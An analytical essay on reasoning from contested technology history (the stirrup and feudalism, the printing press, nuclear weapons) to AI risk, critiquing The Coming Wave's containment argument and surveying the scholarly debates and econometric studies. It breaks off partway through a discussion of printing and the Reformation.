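# How much weight contested technology history deserves in arguments about AI risk

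## What an argument from technology history to AI contains

Nobody can observe advanced AI's effects on a society in advance, so people who write about its risks often reason from older technologies whose effects have already occurred. A historical analogy is an argument that AI will resemble an earlier case in one more respect because the two are alike in others. The earlier case, such as the spread of printing, is called the source case.

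*The Coming Wave* (2023), a bestseller about AI and synthetic biology by Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar, contains three of the most common source cases: the stirrup, printing and nuclear weapons. Suleyman co-founded the AI company DeepMind and later became chief executive of Microsoft AI. The chapter on the future of nations opens with the stirrup. In their account, Charles Martel, leader of the Franks, recognized the value of stirrups for heavy cavalry and seized church lands to pay for horses and riders, which began an exchange of land for military service that grew into feudalism. They use printing as an example of an invention with effects its maker did not intend. Suleyman writes, in a passage that Rowe (2025) reprinted in *From the Page*, that Gutenberg only wanted to make money from Bibles, yet his press "catalyzed the Scientific Revolution and the Reformation". Nuclear weapons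 are harder to fit into the pattern because they are a powerful technology that did not spread everywhere.

### The argument of *The Coming Wave*

These stories support one premise of a longer argument. Suleyman and Bhaskar hold that technologies spread in waves, each built around a general-purpose technology, meaning one that people use across most of the economy, that keeps improving and that leads to further inventions, as electricity did. Demand pushes costs down, lower costs bring in more users, and inventors lose control of what those users do. In their account, AI and synthetic biology make up the next wave, and four features make it harder to control than earlier ones: a small actor can have an enormous effect, the technologies improve very fast, they have uses almost everywhere, and they operate with growing autonomy. Rivalry between states, the prospect of profit and an open research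 culture all drive their development. The result is a dilemma between catastrophe, if the tools spread freely, and a surveillance state, if governments restrict them tightly enough to prevent catastrophe.

The book's proposed solution is "containment", the ability to monitor, curtail, control and perhaps close down a technology. The first chapter declares containment impossible, the thirteenth insists that it must be possible, and the fourteenth lists ten steps toward it, including safety research, audits, export controls and treaties. *AI's Wave*, a 2024 review by Mitcham and Fuchs, estimates that three-fourths of the book argues for "not possible". It adds that professional historians of technology would find the wave metaphor simplistic.

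Suleyman and Bhaskar draw conclusions of varying strength from the history. In *The Coming Wave*, they write that "almost every" foundational technology becomes cheaper and easier to use and ends up spreading widely. In a summary of the book for the Next Big Idea Club, they call this spread "the default" and see compelling reasons to expect it again. In *Containment for AI*, Suleyman (2024) drops the "almost" and calls it inevitable that AI will spread as the hand axe, the printing press, the combustion engine and the internet did.

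The evidence in that essay is two examples of technologies spreading. Europe had one printing press in the 1440s and around 1,000 fifty years later. Carl Benz had sold 69 cars eight years after he invented the first practical automobile, and a little over a century later the world had more than two billion combustion engines. Both technologies did spread, but the examples are as consistent with technologies usually spreading as with their inevitably spreading, and anyone deciding whether containment is worth attempting needs to know which is true.

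Nuclear weapons are an apparent exception to the claim that "every" technology spreads. Suleyman replies that thousands of warheads remain in service, that new states keep trying to build them, and that accidents and close calls have been frequent, so the weapons are at best "a very partial and uneasy exception". Only the point about new states concerns the technology's spread rather than its safety. In the book, Suleyman and Bhaskar also describe nuclear technology as having stayed contained, and they credit deliberate nonproliferation policy along with the cost and complexity of the weapons.

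### Four steps, and how each can fail

An argument of this kind has four steps:

1. The historical claim, which states what happened in the source case and what caused it.
2. The causal reading, which is the "because" inside the historical claim. It needs a check of its own, since people can agree on the events and disagree about the cause.
3. The transfer, which goes from a pattern in the source case to a conclusion about AI.
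4. The choice of cases, which is the decision to consult this episode and leave others out.

Each step can fail while the other three hold. Printing can also serve as an example of failed containment. Suleyman and Bhaskar cite the Ottoman Empire's failed attempt to restrict the press, according to US Air Force captain Brad Worley's review of *The Coming Wave* for Air University. Spelled out, the argument is roughly that a powerful state banned printing, the ban failed because demand overwhelmed it, demand for AI is at least as strong, and so a ban on AI would fail too.

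Historians doubt that the sultans issued a general ban. If they never did, or if nobody enforced it, there was no containment to fail and the argument loses its evidence. Its conclusion about AI may still be true for other reasons.

Suppose the ban was real and did lapse, but because a later ruler wanted printed books for his own purposes. The argument would then be right about the events but wrong about their cause. The episode would suggest that a ban lasts as long as the ruler wants it to, which is nearly the opposite of the argument's lesson.

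Or suppose that demand did break the ban. A competent workshop could build a press out of wood and metal, while training a leading AI model takes large numbers of advanced chips that only a few companies can make. A government might therefore be able to control the chips, even though none could have controlled the materials for a press. Suleyman and Bhaskar rely on this difference when they recommend export controls on chips as a way to buy time. The comparison can also fail in the other direction, because anyone who gets hold of a trained model's files can copy them for almost nothing, which nobody could do with a press. A failed comparison therefore does not automatically favour the optimist or the pessimist.

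The last part of the argument is the choice of cases. The Ottoman story could be accurate, well explained and relevant to AI, and still be one failure picked from a record with many successes. P2P Foundation's *Technological Containment*, a wiki page that paraphrases the book, lists more failures from it: the crossbow, the flying shuttle (a weaving device), and the resistance to foreign technology in Tokugawa Japan and Qing China. Gregory, in *The Coming Wave book review*, calls the examples cherry-picked and lists technologies that governments have regulated effectively, including guns, cars, chemical weapons and crossbows.

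So the crossbow is on both lists. Gregory's explanation is that Suleyman first uses "containment" to mean the complete removal of a technology and later uses it to mean something closer to regulation. That is a little harsh, since the book's glossary defines the term to include everything from monitoring to closing down. But a definition that wide lets one writer count the crossbow as a failure of containment and another count it as a success.

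### Causes and counterfactuals

Every causal reading implies a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened without the technology or policy. The claim that the stirrup created feudalism, for example, implies that without it the Frankish kings would not have granted land in return for mounted service, or would have granted far less. Historians cannot test this directly, but they can check whether the land grants began before the stirrup arrived and whether other peoples had stirrups without developing feudalism.

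People can easily skip that check if they already accept technological determinism, the view that technology, more than politics, economics or culture, decides how societies change. The sociologist Walden Bello accuses Suleyman of such determinism in *AI Techno-Determinism and Techno-Pessimism*, an otherwise fairly admiring review in Foreign Policy In Focus. He cites the stirrup passage as the plainest example and complains that the book mostly describes technology influencing society, rather than the reverse.

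The charge of techno-determinism seems only partly right. Suleyman and Bhaskar explicitly disown the view in their chapter on incentives, where states, investors and ambitious researchers push technology forward, and even their stirrup story depends on Martel's decision to take land from the church. But they write in chapter 1 that expansion is "the inherent nature of technology", and they end the stirrup passage with a social revolution that arrived along with the device.

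The *Select bibliography* of *The Coming Wave* gives some idea of where the book's stories come from. It includes *Medieval Technology & Social Change* (1962) by Lynn White Jr., the historian who made the stirrup thesis famous. The book's phrase "apparently simple innovation" closely echoes White's remark, quoted on the University of Oxford's *Stirrups* page, that few inventions have been so simple or so catalytic. The list also has Elizabeth Eisenstein's *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979), which did for printing much of what White did for the stirrup, and *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994), Merritt Roe Smith and Leo Marx's edited volume on technological determinism.

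The bibliography omits the main critics of the two theses. Peter Sawyer, Rodney Hilton, Donald Bullough and Bernard Bachrach all disputed White's account of the stirrup, and Adrian Johns disputed Eisenstein's account of print. The bibliography is selective and the book has separate endnotes, so the omissions do not prove that Suleyman and Bhaskar never read these critics. A reader who follows up the list will find a general warning about determinism and the original theses on the stirrup and the press, but not the best-known replies to those theses.

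### Reference classes and base rates

The choice of cases matters most when someone uses history to estimate a probability. A reference class is the set of past cases with which a new case is grouped to estimate how it will turn out, and the base rate is the share of those past cases that had a given outcome. Worley reports that Suleyman counts 24 earlier general-purpose technologies, all of which spread across the globe. Assigning AI to that class gives a base rate of 24 out of 24 for global spread.

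An invention is called a "general-purpose technology" only after it comes into use across most of an economy. One that a government stopped early, or that few people wanted, would not be on the list. The 100 percent figure therefore comes largely from the definition, and it would be the same even if governments often stopped inventions early. If AI is instead classed with militarily sensitive technologies, where nuclear weapons are a member rather than an exception, the base rate of unrestricted spread will be lower. AI could reasonably be placed in both classes.

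### Alarm and reassurance from the same past

Suleyman is easy to criticize because he sets out his history at length, but every side of the debate uses the same method. Yuval Noah Harari, in *Nexus* (2024), uses the witch-hunts that followed the spread of printing to warn that more information does not by itself bring more truth. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), point to the slow electrification of factories as a reason to expect AI's economic effects to take decades.

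In 2023 leading machine-learning scientists signed a one-sentence statement that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but did not predict how AI would develop. Proposals for new institutions in the same period applied nuclear history to AI. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) reports that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested a counterpart to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Both proposals depend on AI resembling nuclear technology in whatever respects make such agencies work.

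Nuclear history can also be used to reassure. In a conversation that the Council on Foreign Relations published as *The AI Trilemma*, the writer Sebastian Mallaby suggests that somewhat more powerful Chinese AI might even be stabilising. He refers to the only time anyone used atom bombs in war, in 1945, when the United States had no nuclear-armed rival. The same source case thus supports both a call for strict international control and an argument for worrying less about a competitor's progress. The two arguments draw on different parts of that history, and each needs its own causal reading and its own transfer to AI.

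### Four jobs an analogy can do

The weight of an analogy is how much it should change the probability a reasonable person assigns to the conclusion. It depends on how sound the four steps are and on what the analogy is for.

Some analogies only suggest a question. The stirrup story might lead someone to ask which groups a government will have to reward, and with what, before it can make full military use of AI. That question would be worth asking even if White were wrong about every detail of Frankish cavalry, but the story should not change anyone's estimate of the answer.

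An analogy can also prove that something is possible, and one solid case is enough for this, whether or not it is typical. Most countries still have no nuclear weapons eighty years after Hiroshima, which refutes the claim that every powerful technology soon reaches everyone. The facts alone show that a technology can stay rare, but the claim that treaties can keep it rare also needs the causal reading that treaties helped keep nuclear weapons rare. Showing that either is possible for AI also requires a transfer from the nuclear case.

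A third use of history is to illustrate a mechanism. The motor car, for example, shows how falling costs and growing demand can reinforce each other. To apply this to AI, someone has to show that the parts of the mechanism are present there, for instance that the price of using a model of given ability is falling and that use is rising in response. Most of the support then comes from the data on AI, and the car mainly helps to explain the mechanism, so the argument loses less than one might expect if a historian overturns the story about the car.

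Estimating a frequency requires the most historical evidence. It takes a whole reference class, including the failures and forgotten cases, and an outcome defined before counting. Even a vivid, well-documented episode counts as only one observation.

Much bad reasoning comes from taking an analogy that serves one of these purposes well and treating it as if it also served another. In *Containment for AI*, Suleyman uses presses and engines to illustrate how technologies spread, then draws a conclusion about what is inevitable, which is a claim about frequency. Gregory makes a similar mistake in arguing for reassurance when he writes that many technologies have shaped the world and that, so far, people have always been able to adapt. He does not count the cases or say what would qualify as a failure to adapt. If failure means the end of civilisation, there is a further problem. Nobody would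 be writing reviews after such a failure, so any reviewer would find a clean record whether the past risks had been small or large.

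## The stirrup and feudalism: how a famous causal claim failed

In the first chapter of *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962), Lynn White Jr. argued that the stirrup led to feudalism. Feudalism, as historians then used the word, meant that a lord granted land to a warrior, his vassal, who in return swore loyalty and fought for him, usually on horseback. Its origins were a major question for medieval historians, and White's answer started a dispute that resurfaced repeatedly over about thirty years. *The Great Stirrup Controversy*, Hemming's chapter in an open textbook, traces the whole dispute.

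White was repairing an older theory. In the late nineteenth century the German legal historian Heinrich Brunner had argued that Charles Martel built up a mounted army after fighting Muslim raiders at Poitiers in 732, and seized church land to pay for it. White accepted nearly all of this. But he pointed out, as Roland (2009) recounts in *War and Technology*, that Martel had begun taking church land before the battle, so the battle could not have been the reason. *The Stirrup Controversy* (Sloan, 1994), a long post to a medievalists' mailing list, quotes White's verdict that Brunner's structure of hypotheses stood "save its keystone". The costly reform now needed another motive. White wrote that the explanation would come from archaeology, not the documents, and he proposed the stirrup.

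His argument runs as follows:

1. The stirrup, an Asian invention, reached the Franks in the early eighth century.
2. Around 730, Martel saw its military value before his contemporaries did.
3. Stirrups braced the rider, who could now drive a lance home with the force of the charging horse. Historians call this mounted shock combat.
4. The Frankish army shifted from infantry to cavalry to exploit the new technique.
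5. Warhorses were expensive, so Martel granted land to men who would serve as cavalry.
6. The grants grew into feudalism, which Martel's successors spread over much of Europe within two generations.

White gave names, places and dates, so other historians could check him.

### When the Franks got stirrups

White thought that stirrups came to the West through the Islamic world after 700. Penn, Russell and Wilson (2021), in *On the Roman-Byzantine adoption of the stirrup once more*, date the stirrup's arrival in Europe considerably earlier. Archaeologists have found hundreds of stirrups in the graves of the Avars, a steppe people who settled in the Carpathian basin in the sixth century. The Byzantine army had adopted stirrups by about 600. Penn and colleagues add an iron stirrup from Aphrodisias, in modern Turkey, found in a deposit with coins from the 640s.

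The evidence for stirrups among the Franks is thin, and most of it is later than Martel. According to Hemming's *The Pictorial Evidence*, no securely dated manuscript picture of a stirrup is older than the early ninth century. One of the first shows a spearman in the Apocalypse of Valenciennes, which a Carolingian artist painted between about 800 and 825. The military historian Matthew Bennett concluded in 1995 that the West did not use stirrups until at least the mid-ninth century, but the Valenciennes picture suggests that this date is a little too late.

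The lack of stirrup finds from Martel's time is only weak evidence against White. The Franks had once buried their dead with plenty of equipment, but the custom dwindled as the Carolingian period began, according to another page of the KPU textbook. If Martel's horsemen did have stirrups, few would have ended up where archaeologists could find them.

White filled the gap with indirect evidence, including a change in Frankish spears, which acquired a crossbar, or "wings", below the blade. The engineer John Lienhard, who retold White's argument for a general audience, explains that without the crossbar a lance would go through its victim and the rider could not get it back. *Carolingian Arms and Armor in the Ninth Century* supports White on the date, placing the first winged lances on the Continent no earlier than the eighth century. But a new spear is poor evidence of stirrups if riders could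 strike hard without them. On the direct evidence, the Franks could have adopted the stirrup at almost any time between the seventh century and the early ninth, while White's argument works only if they did so just before Martel began taking church land.

### How much Martel relied on cavalry

The first strong attack on the thesis was "Technical Determinism", a 1963 review article in which Peter Sawyer dealt with the stirrup and Rodney Hilton with White's chapter on the plough. Sawyer objected that the stirrup made new methods possible but not inevitable, so its arrival could not by itself explain why the Franks changed their army or their society. According to Hemming, in *Sources & Suggestions for Further Research*, Kelly DeVries, who later surveyed the controversy, found Sawyer's tone too harsh and emotional. The objection is still a good one, though it neither depends on White's dates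 being wrong nor shows that they are.

In 1970, Donald Bullough and Bernard Bachrach each published articles presenting contrary evidence from extensive work in the primary sources. Bachrach went through White's points one by one. *Warfare and Society in the Carolingian Ostmark* quotes his conclusion that "the decisive arm" of Martel's forces and those of his sons "was not cavalry", and Bullough came to much the same view. Both stressed that Carolingian armies often had to besiege fortifications or operate in marshes along rivers, where a charge with lances would have been impractical. At Poitiers, the Franks seem to have fought on foot.

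This damages White's argument more than a wrong date would. He had used the stirrup to explain the sudden and urgent demand for cavalry under Martel and his sons. If there was no such demand, there is nothing for the stirrup to explain. DeVries noted in 1992 that neither White nor any other historian had answered Bullough and Bachrach.

Cavalry did become more important, but slowly. In *War in the Middle Ages* (1980), the French historian Philippe Contamine accepts that it had a larger role in parts of western Europe by Charlemagne's time, in the late eighth century, but argues that stirrups and the tactics they allowed were adopted only in some places. The Anglo-Saxons knew about stirrups but did not use them at Hastings in 1066. The Bayeux Tapestry, from about 1080, shows Norman horsemen with stirrups, but many still throw their lances or stab overhand. Only some hold the lance couched,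 meaning clamped under the arm so that the horse's momentum drives it. The revolution White described depended on this technique, which was still not standard three and a half centuries after Martel.

### Trials with Roman saddles

White also claimed that a horseman needs stirrups to keep his seat when a heavy blow lands. Peter Connolly, an expert on the Roman army, spent years reconstructing Roman cavalry saddles from archaeological finds and published his first successful version in 1986. The saddle has four horns that hold the rider in place. Ann Hyland, a historian who was also a professional rider and horse trainer, put one of Connolly's saddles on her own horse and found that she could use a thrusting spear effectively without stirrups. Hemming considers it settled that stirrups are not necessary for high-impact mounted combat, even with a heavy lance.

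One competent rider without stirrups is enough to refute the claim that they were necessary. The trials don't show whether eighth-century Frankish saddles gave as much support as Roman ones, or how much stirrups add. In 2016, Alan Williams, David Edge and Tobias Capwell found that stirrups increased the force of a lance blow by less than 30 percent, a difference they considered insignificant. By contrast, the improved war saddles and lance rests of the fifteenth century doubled the energy that reached the target.

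Historical evidence supports the results of the trials. Sloan lists armoured cavalry who fought successfully without stirrups long before 700, and steppe archers did so for centuries. Hemming points out in *Origins of the True Stirrup* that better riders need stirrups less. She reports the historian Pamela Crossley's suggestion that later steppe empires adopted stirrups because they needed far more horsemen than before and had to make do with less skilled ones. If Crossley is right, the stirrup made cavalry less exclusive, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that it produced a small class of highly specialised warriors. Most scholars now accept Philip Rance's view, which Penn and colleagues quote, that stirrups "probably made easier what was already possible".

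### From cavalry to feudalism

Even if Martel had built his army around stirrups and lances, feudalism would not have followed automatically. The Byzantines and the Arabs had armoured cavalry with stirrups but no feudalism, and, as Sloan complains, White never dealt with these cases. The Lombards of northern Italy also had heavily armoured horsemen without a feudal system, and after Charlemagne conquered them they became his main strike force against the Avars. Rulers could raise cavalry in several ways, so something else about the Frankish kingdom must have led its rulers to grant land in return for military service.

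The causation may also run the other way, with the political order producing the mounted warrior. Sloan suggests that a leader who already keeps a small retinue of strong men will naturally give them the best equipment for fighting as individuals, which means horses and armour. Hans Delbrück argued around 1900 that good infantry depends on a society that encourages discipline and teamwork, and that the Franks did not have such a society. Stephen Morillo has since argued similarly that cavalry dominates where governments are too weak to train infantry properly. These accounts are no easier to prove than White's, but they fit the main facts at least as well.

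The dates are a problem at this end of the argument too. *Fireside Friday, July 12, 2024* (2024), a post on the historian Bret Devereaux's blog ACOUP, allows that Martel's leases of land may contain some early roots of the later system. But Martel used them only sporadically, and the counts who ran the kingdom's districts were mostly appointees whom the king could dismiss. Their titles became hereditary, and the kingdom came to rest on ties between lords and vassals, only in the ninth and tenth centuries. That was a century or more later, with civil wars and Viking raids in between. Some of the older military historians whom Sloan cites thought the raids were the real cause, because they made local defence urgent and so gave power to local lords.

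Medievalists have also distrusted the word "feudalism" since 1974, when Elizabeth Brown published an article on "the tyranny of a construct". As ACOUP explains, the term combines a political system based on vassals, an economy of large rural estates (manorialism) and the half-free status of peasants (serfdom). These coexisted in parts of Europe for a few hundred years, but none requires the others, and large estates with dependent farmers existed in many kinds of agrarian societies. White's argument therefore bears at most on why some lords gave land to horsemen, although "the stirrup created feudalism" sounds like an explanation of a whole civilisation.

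### What remains of the thesis

The Roman saddle trials refuted the idea that a mounted warrior needs stirrups for a firm seat, and no later discovery is likely to make it credible again. The claims about Martel's army failed when checked against texts and artefacts. That failure is less final because a rich eighth-century find could change the evidence, but nobody has revived White's causal argument since 1970. How military change shaped early medieval society is still an open question. Hyun Jin Kim recently proposed that many of the period's political structures came from Inner Asian traditions that steppe peoples brought west from the fifth century onward.

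White's best defender, Alex Roland, argues in a 2009 essay that critics attacked White for a determinism he had gone out of his way to avoid. White called the stirrup a catalyst and wrote that a new device opens a door without forcing anyone through it. Sawyer made a similar point against him. Roland had already reassessed the book at length in *Once More into the Stirrups* (2003). According to Hemming, Roland judges it there to be still worth reading if students get some warnings with it. He attributes part of the overstatement to the chapter's origin as a public lecture, and adds that White was in some ways too skilful a writer for his own good.

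Those who see lasting value in the book find it largely in its method. White used archaeology, images and the history of words to study people who left little writing. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Student Book Review* (2016), which agrees with Roland, says that historians adopted the method while rejecting many of the results. Lienhard goes further in the University of Houston's *Revisiting Stirrups*. He takes Roland to mean that the critics reasserted the importance of White's generalisation by challenging it so forcefully.

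Roland seems right about the method and mostly right about determinism, although Sloan finds White's closing passage on the stirrup "unequivocal". But even if the stirrup was only a catalyst, it had to be present when the political change happened, and the evidence from 1970 suggests that little changed under Martel. The defence also makes the story harder to apply to AI, because if an invention only makes a political change possible, knowing about the invention does not tell us whether the change will come. White might have agreed, since he conceded in *Technology Assessment from the Stance of a Medieval Historian* (1974) that history "can offer no solutions", only better questions.

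### A statistical study of horses and states

A weaker claim than White's is that fighting on horseback tends to change how people govern themselves. *Horses, Battles, and the State* (Kumagai 2022), an economics paper from Brown University, tests a version of this claim on data covering several thousand years.

The main difficulty is that strong states may acquire cavalry, so a correlation between the two would not show that cavalry builds states. Kumagai therefore looks for influences on the spread of cavalry that should have no other connection with state-building. He uses two, distance from Tell el-Ajjul in Gaza, where the oldest known metal horse bit was found, and an index of whether horses were native to a region and how well the climate suited them. Kumagai uses these to predict how long ago cavalry appeared in each place, then checks whether places with earlier predicted dates had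 more ancient cities, longer histories of statehood and more levels of authority above the village. The relationship is positive throughout, in data that include state histories for 159 present-day countries and an atlas of more than 1,200 precolonial societies.

A second test uses the Americas, where horses died out around the end of the last ice age and returned only with Europeans. Regions where horses then became more available also had more state formation and more battles.

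Neither test is conclusive. Gaza is close to some of the earliest farming societies, so distance from it could partly measure distance from early civilisation, but Kumagai's result holds after controlling for farming, trade routes and the spread of iron. The American test is harder to interpret because horses arrived along with guns, epidemics and European governments.

Taken at face value, the study is decent evidence that cavalry mattered to political development on average, and it covers the many cases that a claim about frequency needs. But it does not support White's argument. It concerns the metal bit rather than the stirrup, and the Assyrians were using cavalry extensively by about 900 BCE, some sixteen centuries before Martel. We also cannot infer from an average across many societies what happened in one kingdom around 730. The biggest problem for White is that Kumagai's outcome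 is the centralised state, whereas feudalism is associated with places where central authority was weak. If cavalry usually strengthened central government, White would need to explain why it did the opposite among the Franks.

### Why the story survives

Specialists had abandoned the strong version of the thesis by the mid-1990s, but textbooks have been slower to drop it. The 2021 edition of *Medieval Europe: A Short History*, by Judith Bennett and Sandy Bardsley, credits the stirrup with "two direct effects", a reliance on cavalry instead of infantry and a new class of full-time fighters, whom vassalage then supported. Hemming, who quotes the passage, notes that it is very close to White's formulation. Bennett and Bardsley kept this causal story even though they explain, just before the passage, what is wrong with the term "feudalism".

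*The Coming Wave* repeated the story two years later in an argument about AI. You On AI Field Guide's *Medieval Technology and Social Change*, an online entry on White's book, does mention the critics, but its conclusion that his theses were "often overstated" and need qualification is too mild, because specialists gave up the causal argument.

Part of the explanation is surely that White's version is short, has one cause and is beautifully written. Hemming warns students that this makes it easy to be convinced by him. Few people will repeat the corrected version in conversation, which is that cavalry became more important gradually, for several reasons, at different speeds in different places. White also had the advantage of being first. In *Determined disjunction*, Walton (2019) credits him and his book with largely creating the study of medieval technology, so a newcomer is likely to meet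 the thesis well before the replies, which are scattered through specialist journals.

A less obvious reason is that most parts of the story are individually true. Stirrups did reach Europe from Asia, Frankish armies did come to use more cavalry, and lords did grant land in return for mounted service. Someone who looks up any of these will find it confirmed. The errors are in the dates and the causal links between the parts, which a quick fact-check rarely covers.

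Without the stirrup, the idea that a small invention can remake a political order loses its most quotable example. Someone who believed the idea partly because of White should go back to whatever they would have thought without him, but has no reason to believe the reverse. Showing that small inventions leave political orders alone would require cases in which people widely adopted an invention and government changed little. The Byzantine army comes closest, but it shows only that stirrups are not enough on their own. The Frankish kingdom can't serve as such a case, because it changed a great deal between 700 and 1000 and historians still disagree about how much warfare had to do with it. White's mistake therefore doesn't support the view that AI will leave governments largely as they are.

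## The printing press: real effects, disputed causes and a doubtful ban

Printing left far better records than the stirrup did. Johannes Gutenberg developed printing with movable metal type in Mainz around 1450. In *Information Technology and Economic Change*, the economist Jeremiah Dittmar (2011) counts 205 European cities that had a press by 1500 and reports that book prices fell by two-thirds over those fifty years. The British Library's catalogue of the period lists nearly 28,000 printed items, most of them with a place and a date. So it is well established that printing spread fast and made books cheap. It is harder to establish how much the press caused what came next, above all the Reformation and modern science.

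### Eisenstein's case for a revolution

The American historian Elizabeth Eisenstein made the fullest case for a large effect in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979). She complained that historians had always said printing mattered, but hardly any had worked out what it changed for people who could already read. Her answer rests mainly on three mechanisms: dissemination, standardisation and fixity.

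Dissemination means that more copies of more titles reached more readers. A scholar who once had to travel from library to library could now gather competing books on one desk and notice where they disagreed. One of Eisenstein's examples is the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, who as a young man compared tables based on Ptolemy with tables based on Copernicus and found that neither matched his observations of the sky.

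Standardisation means that readers far apart had practically the same page, map or diagram in front of them. A misprint appeared in every copy, but this also meant a printer could publish one list of corrections that worked for every reader, which no scribe could do.

Eisenstein thought fixity was perhaps the most important of printing's effects. Scribes added errors each time they copied a text, so works copied by hand for centuries tended to become less accurate. A printer produced hundreds of matching copies at once. Some were bound to survive, and the next editor could start from the last edition and improve it.

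On this account, the press is why the Italian Renaissance did not fade as earlier revivals of classical learning had, and why astronomers began to improve steadily on ancient data. Eisenstein was careful to call printing "an agent" of change, one among several. Popular versions, such as Suleyman's remark that the press catalysed both the Scientific Revolution and the Reformation, usually leave out the mechanisms, and without them nobody can judge whether the pattern might recur.

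### Johns's reply

Adrian Johns, a historian of science, attacked the claims about standardisation and fixity in *The Nature of the Book* (1998). Most of his evidence comes from early modern London, where readers had good reason to doubt that a printed book was complete, accurate or even by the author on its title page. Printers corrected sheets while the press was running and bound corrected and uncorrected sheets together, so copies of Shakespeare's First Folio (1623) differ from one another. Piracy was common across Europe. Galileo published his first discoveries with the telescope in 1610, and an unauthorised edition with crude copies of his pictures of the moon came out in Frankfurt the same year.

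Johns also discusses the astronomer Tycho, but portrays him quite differently. Tycho set up his own press and paper mill on his island, which he would have had less reason to do if printing reliably produced accurate books.

Johns argues that books became trustworthy only where people worked to make them so, and that fixity came from this work rather than from the press itself. The Stationers' Company, the guild of the London book trade, kept a register of who had the right to print what, and disciplined members who broke the rules. The Royal Society appointed its own printers. Readers learned which booksellers to trust.

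Eisenstein and Johns debated the question in the *American Historical Review* in 2002. Eisenstein objected that London was a poor sample of a book trade that crossed borders and relied heavily on Latin, and that Johns had overlooked the manuscripts that printed books should be compared with. Johns replied that she took the reliability of print for granted instead of explaining how people became able to rely on it.

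Eisenstein seems right about the comparison with manuscripts, since several hundred slightly different copies of the First Folio still gave scattered readers far more text in common than several hundred manuscripts would have. But Johns's objection matters more for reasoning from printing to AI. If reliable knowledge required guilds, learned societies and reputations as well as the press, then the arrival of a press alone does not predict it. A forecaster also has to find out which institutions surround AI, and can't learn that from the history of printing.

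Many specialists have moved away from Eisenstein's argument. Blair and Zeghal (2025), in *Kathryn Schwartz, Book Historian of the Modern Middle East*, write that historians of the European book put it to rest from the early 1990s on, before Johns's book appeared. Başaran (2023), in *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition*, describes how scholars have shifted from a picture of sudden rupture toward one of slow transformation. Part of the reason is that books printed before 1501 looked much like manuscripts, and workshops prepared them in much the same way.

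"Put to rest" is a little strong, though. In "Little Jobs" (2007), the literary scholar Peter Stallybrass defended the idea of a printing revolution. He pointed out that printers lived largely off small jobs such as forms, notices and almanacs. Some of the earliest items printed in Mainz, in 1454 and 1455, were indulgences, certificates that remitted punishment for sin, with blanks where the buyer's name had to be written by hand. Stallybrass argues that one of the most revolutionary effects of printing was to get people to write more. If he is right, the revolution was real but began with paperwork, and historians should look for it there rather than in famous books.

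### Did printing make cities grow?

Dittmar's study fits Stallybrass surprisingly well, though Dittmar was asking a different question, whether the press had any measurable economic effect. Nobody has income figures for individual cities in this period, so he used population, which most economic historians accept as a rough sign of prosperity. He compared cities that had a press by 1500 with similar cities that did not. The two groups grew at about the same rate in the fifteenth century, but between 1500 and 1600, according to his abstract, the printing cities grew 60 percent faster.

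Printers may have picked cities with good prospects. To address this, Dittmar, like Kumagai in the cavalry study, uses what economists call an instrument, an outside influence on who got the technology. Dittmar's instrument is a city's distance from Mainz. Casting good type required a precise alloy of lead, tin and antimony, and the recipe was a trade secret. The first known manual on making type appeared only in 1540. Until 1500, nearly all the printers who founded presses were Germans, most of whom had trained with Gutenberg's circle or its former apprentices. They spread outward from Mainz, so nearby cities were more likely to get a press for reasons that had little to do with their prospects.

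Doubling a city's distance from Mainz lowered its chance of having an early press by about four percentage points and its growth over the following century by about 2 percent. If distance affected growth only through printing, the difference in presses accounts for the whole difference in growth, so dividing the growth difference by the difference in presses gives the effect of a press. After controlling for factors such as rivers, ports and political institutions, Dittmar estimates that a press added 78 percentage points to a city's growth over the century.

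He checked the method in two ways. Distance from Mainz did not predict growth between 1400 and 1500, before printing could have had much effect. When he repeated the exercise with distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice or Wittenberg, he found no significant effect.

These are good checks, but the estimate is very imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95 percent range from about 1 percent of extra growth to more than 200 percent. The simpler comparison, without the instrument, gives about 20 percentage points. Anyone who quotes the 60 percent figure should know that the results range from 20 to 78 points, depending on the method.

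The growth was also concentrated in a few places. In a sample of 202 cities that Dittmar could follow for five centuries, the effect was very large among the 45 ports, though only 16 of them had early presses. Among the 157 inland cities it was small and could easily have been zero. Dittmar plausibly suggests that printing helped trade. The first known printed mathematics textbook, the *Treviso Arithmetic* of 1478, was for young men going into commerce, and printers produced hundreds of manuals on subjects such as business arithmetic and bookkeeping between 1480 and 1550. Merchants with cheap transport by sea could do the most with these skills. Books were heavy and costly to move, which kept much of the benefit local.

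In the same sample, once Dittmar controlled for whether a city had a press, the number of books it printed per inhabitant did not predict its growth. Dittmar suggests that pamphlets, price lists and other small items, which the catalogues mostly miss, may have mattered more. Stallybrass's work, discussed above, is relevant to this suggestion.

Still, an average that depends so heavily on 16 ports is a weak basis for a general law about information technology. Germany and Italy had nearly half of the printing cities in the sixteenth-century comparison, and those cities grew hardly any faster than their neighbours before statistical controls are applied.

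Nobody has found an effect of the printing press on whole economies. The economic historian Gregory Clark called the effect "unmeasurably small", and Joel Mokyr, who ranks the press among the great inventions, also thinks its aggregate effect was slight. Dittmar accepts that no effect appears in the national figures, but he thinks economists missed it because they looked at the printing trade itself, which was tiny, and not at what printing did for other activities.

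Migration could also reconcile the two findings. More people died in early modern cities than were born there, so cities grew by attracting migrants. A port with a press may have grown partly at the expense of places without one. Dittmar's claim that printing accounts for between 18 and 68 percent of European urban growth in the century assumes that this did not happen. He offers some evidence for the assumption, but it is the part of the paper most open to challenge.

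### Printing and the Reformation

Martin Luther's attack on the Catholic Church began in 1517, and his German pamphlets made him, in Dittmar's phrase, "the first best-selling author". Few historians doubt that the movement relied on print. It is harder to establish whether having a press made a city more likely to become Protestant, or whether cities already inclined to reform were also more likely to have presses.

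In *Printing and Protestants* (2014), the economist Jared Rubin also used distance from Mainz as an instrument. He estimated that cities with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1600 than comparable cities without one. These presses predate Luther's protest, so demand for Protestant books cannot explain where they were.

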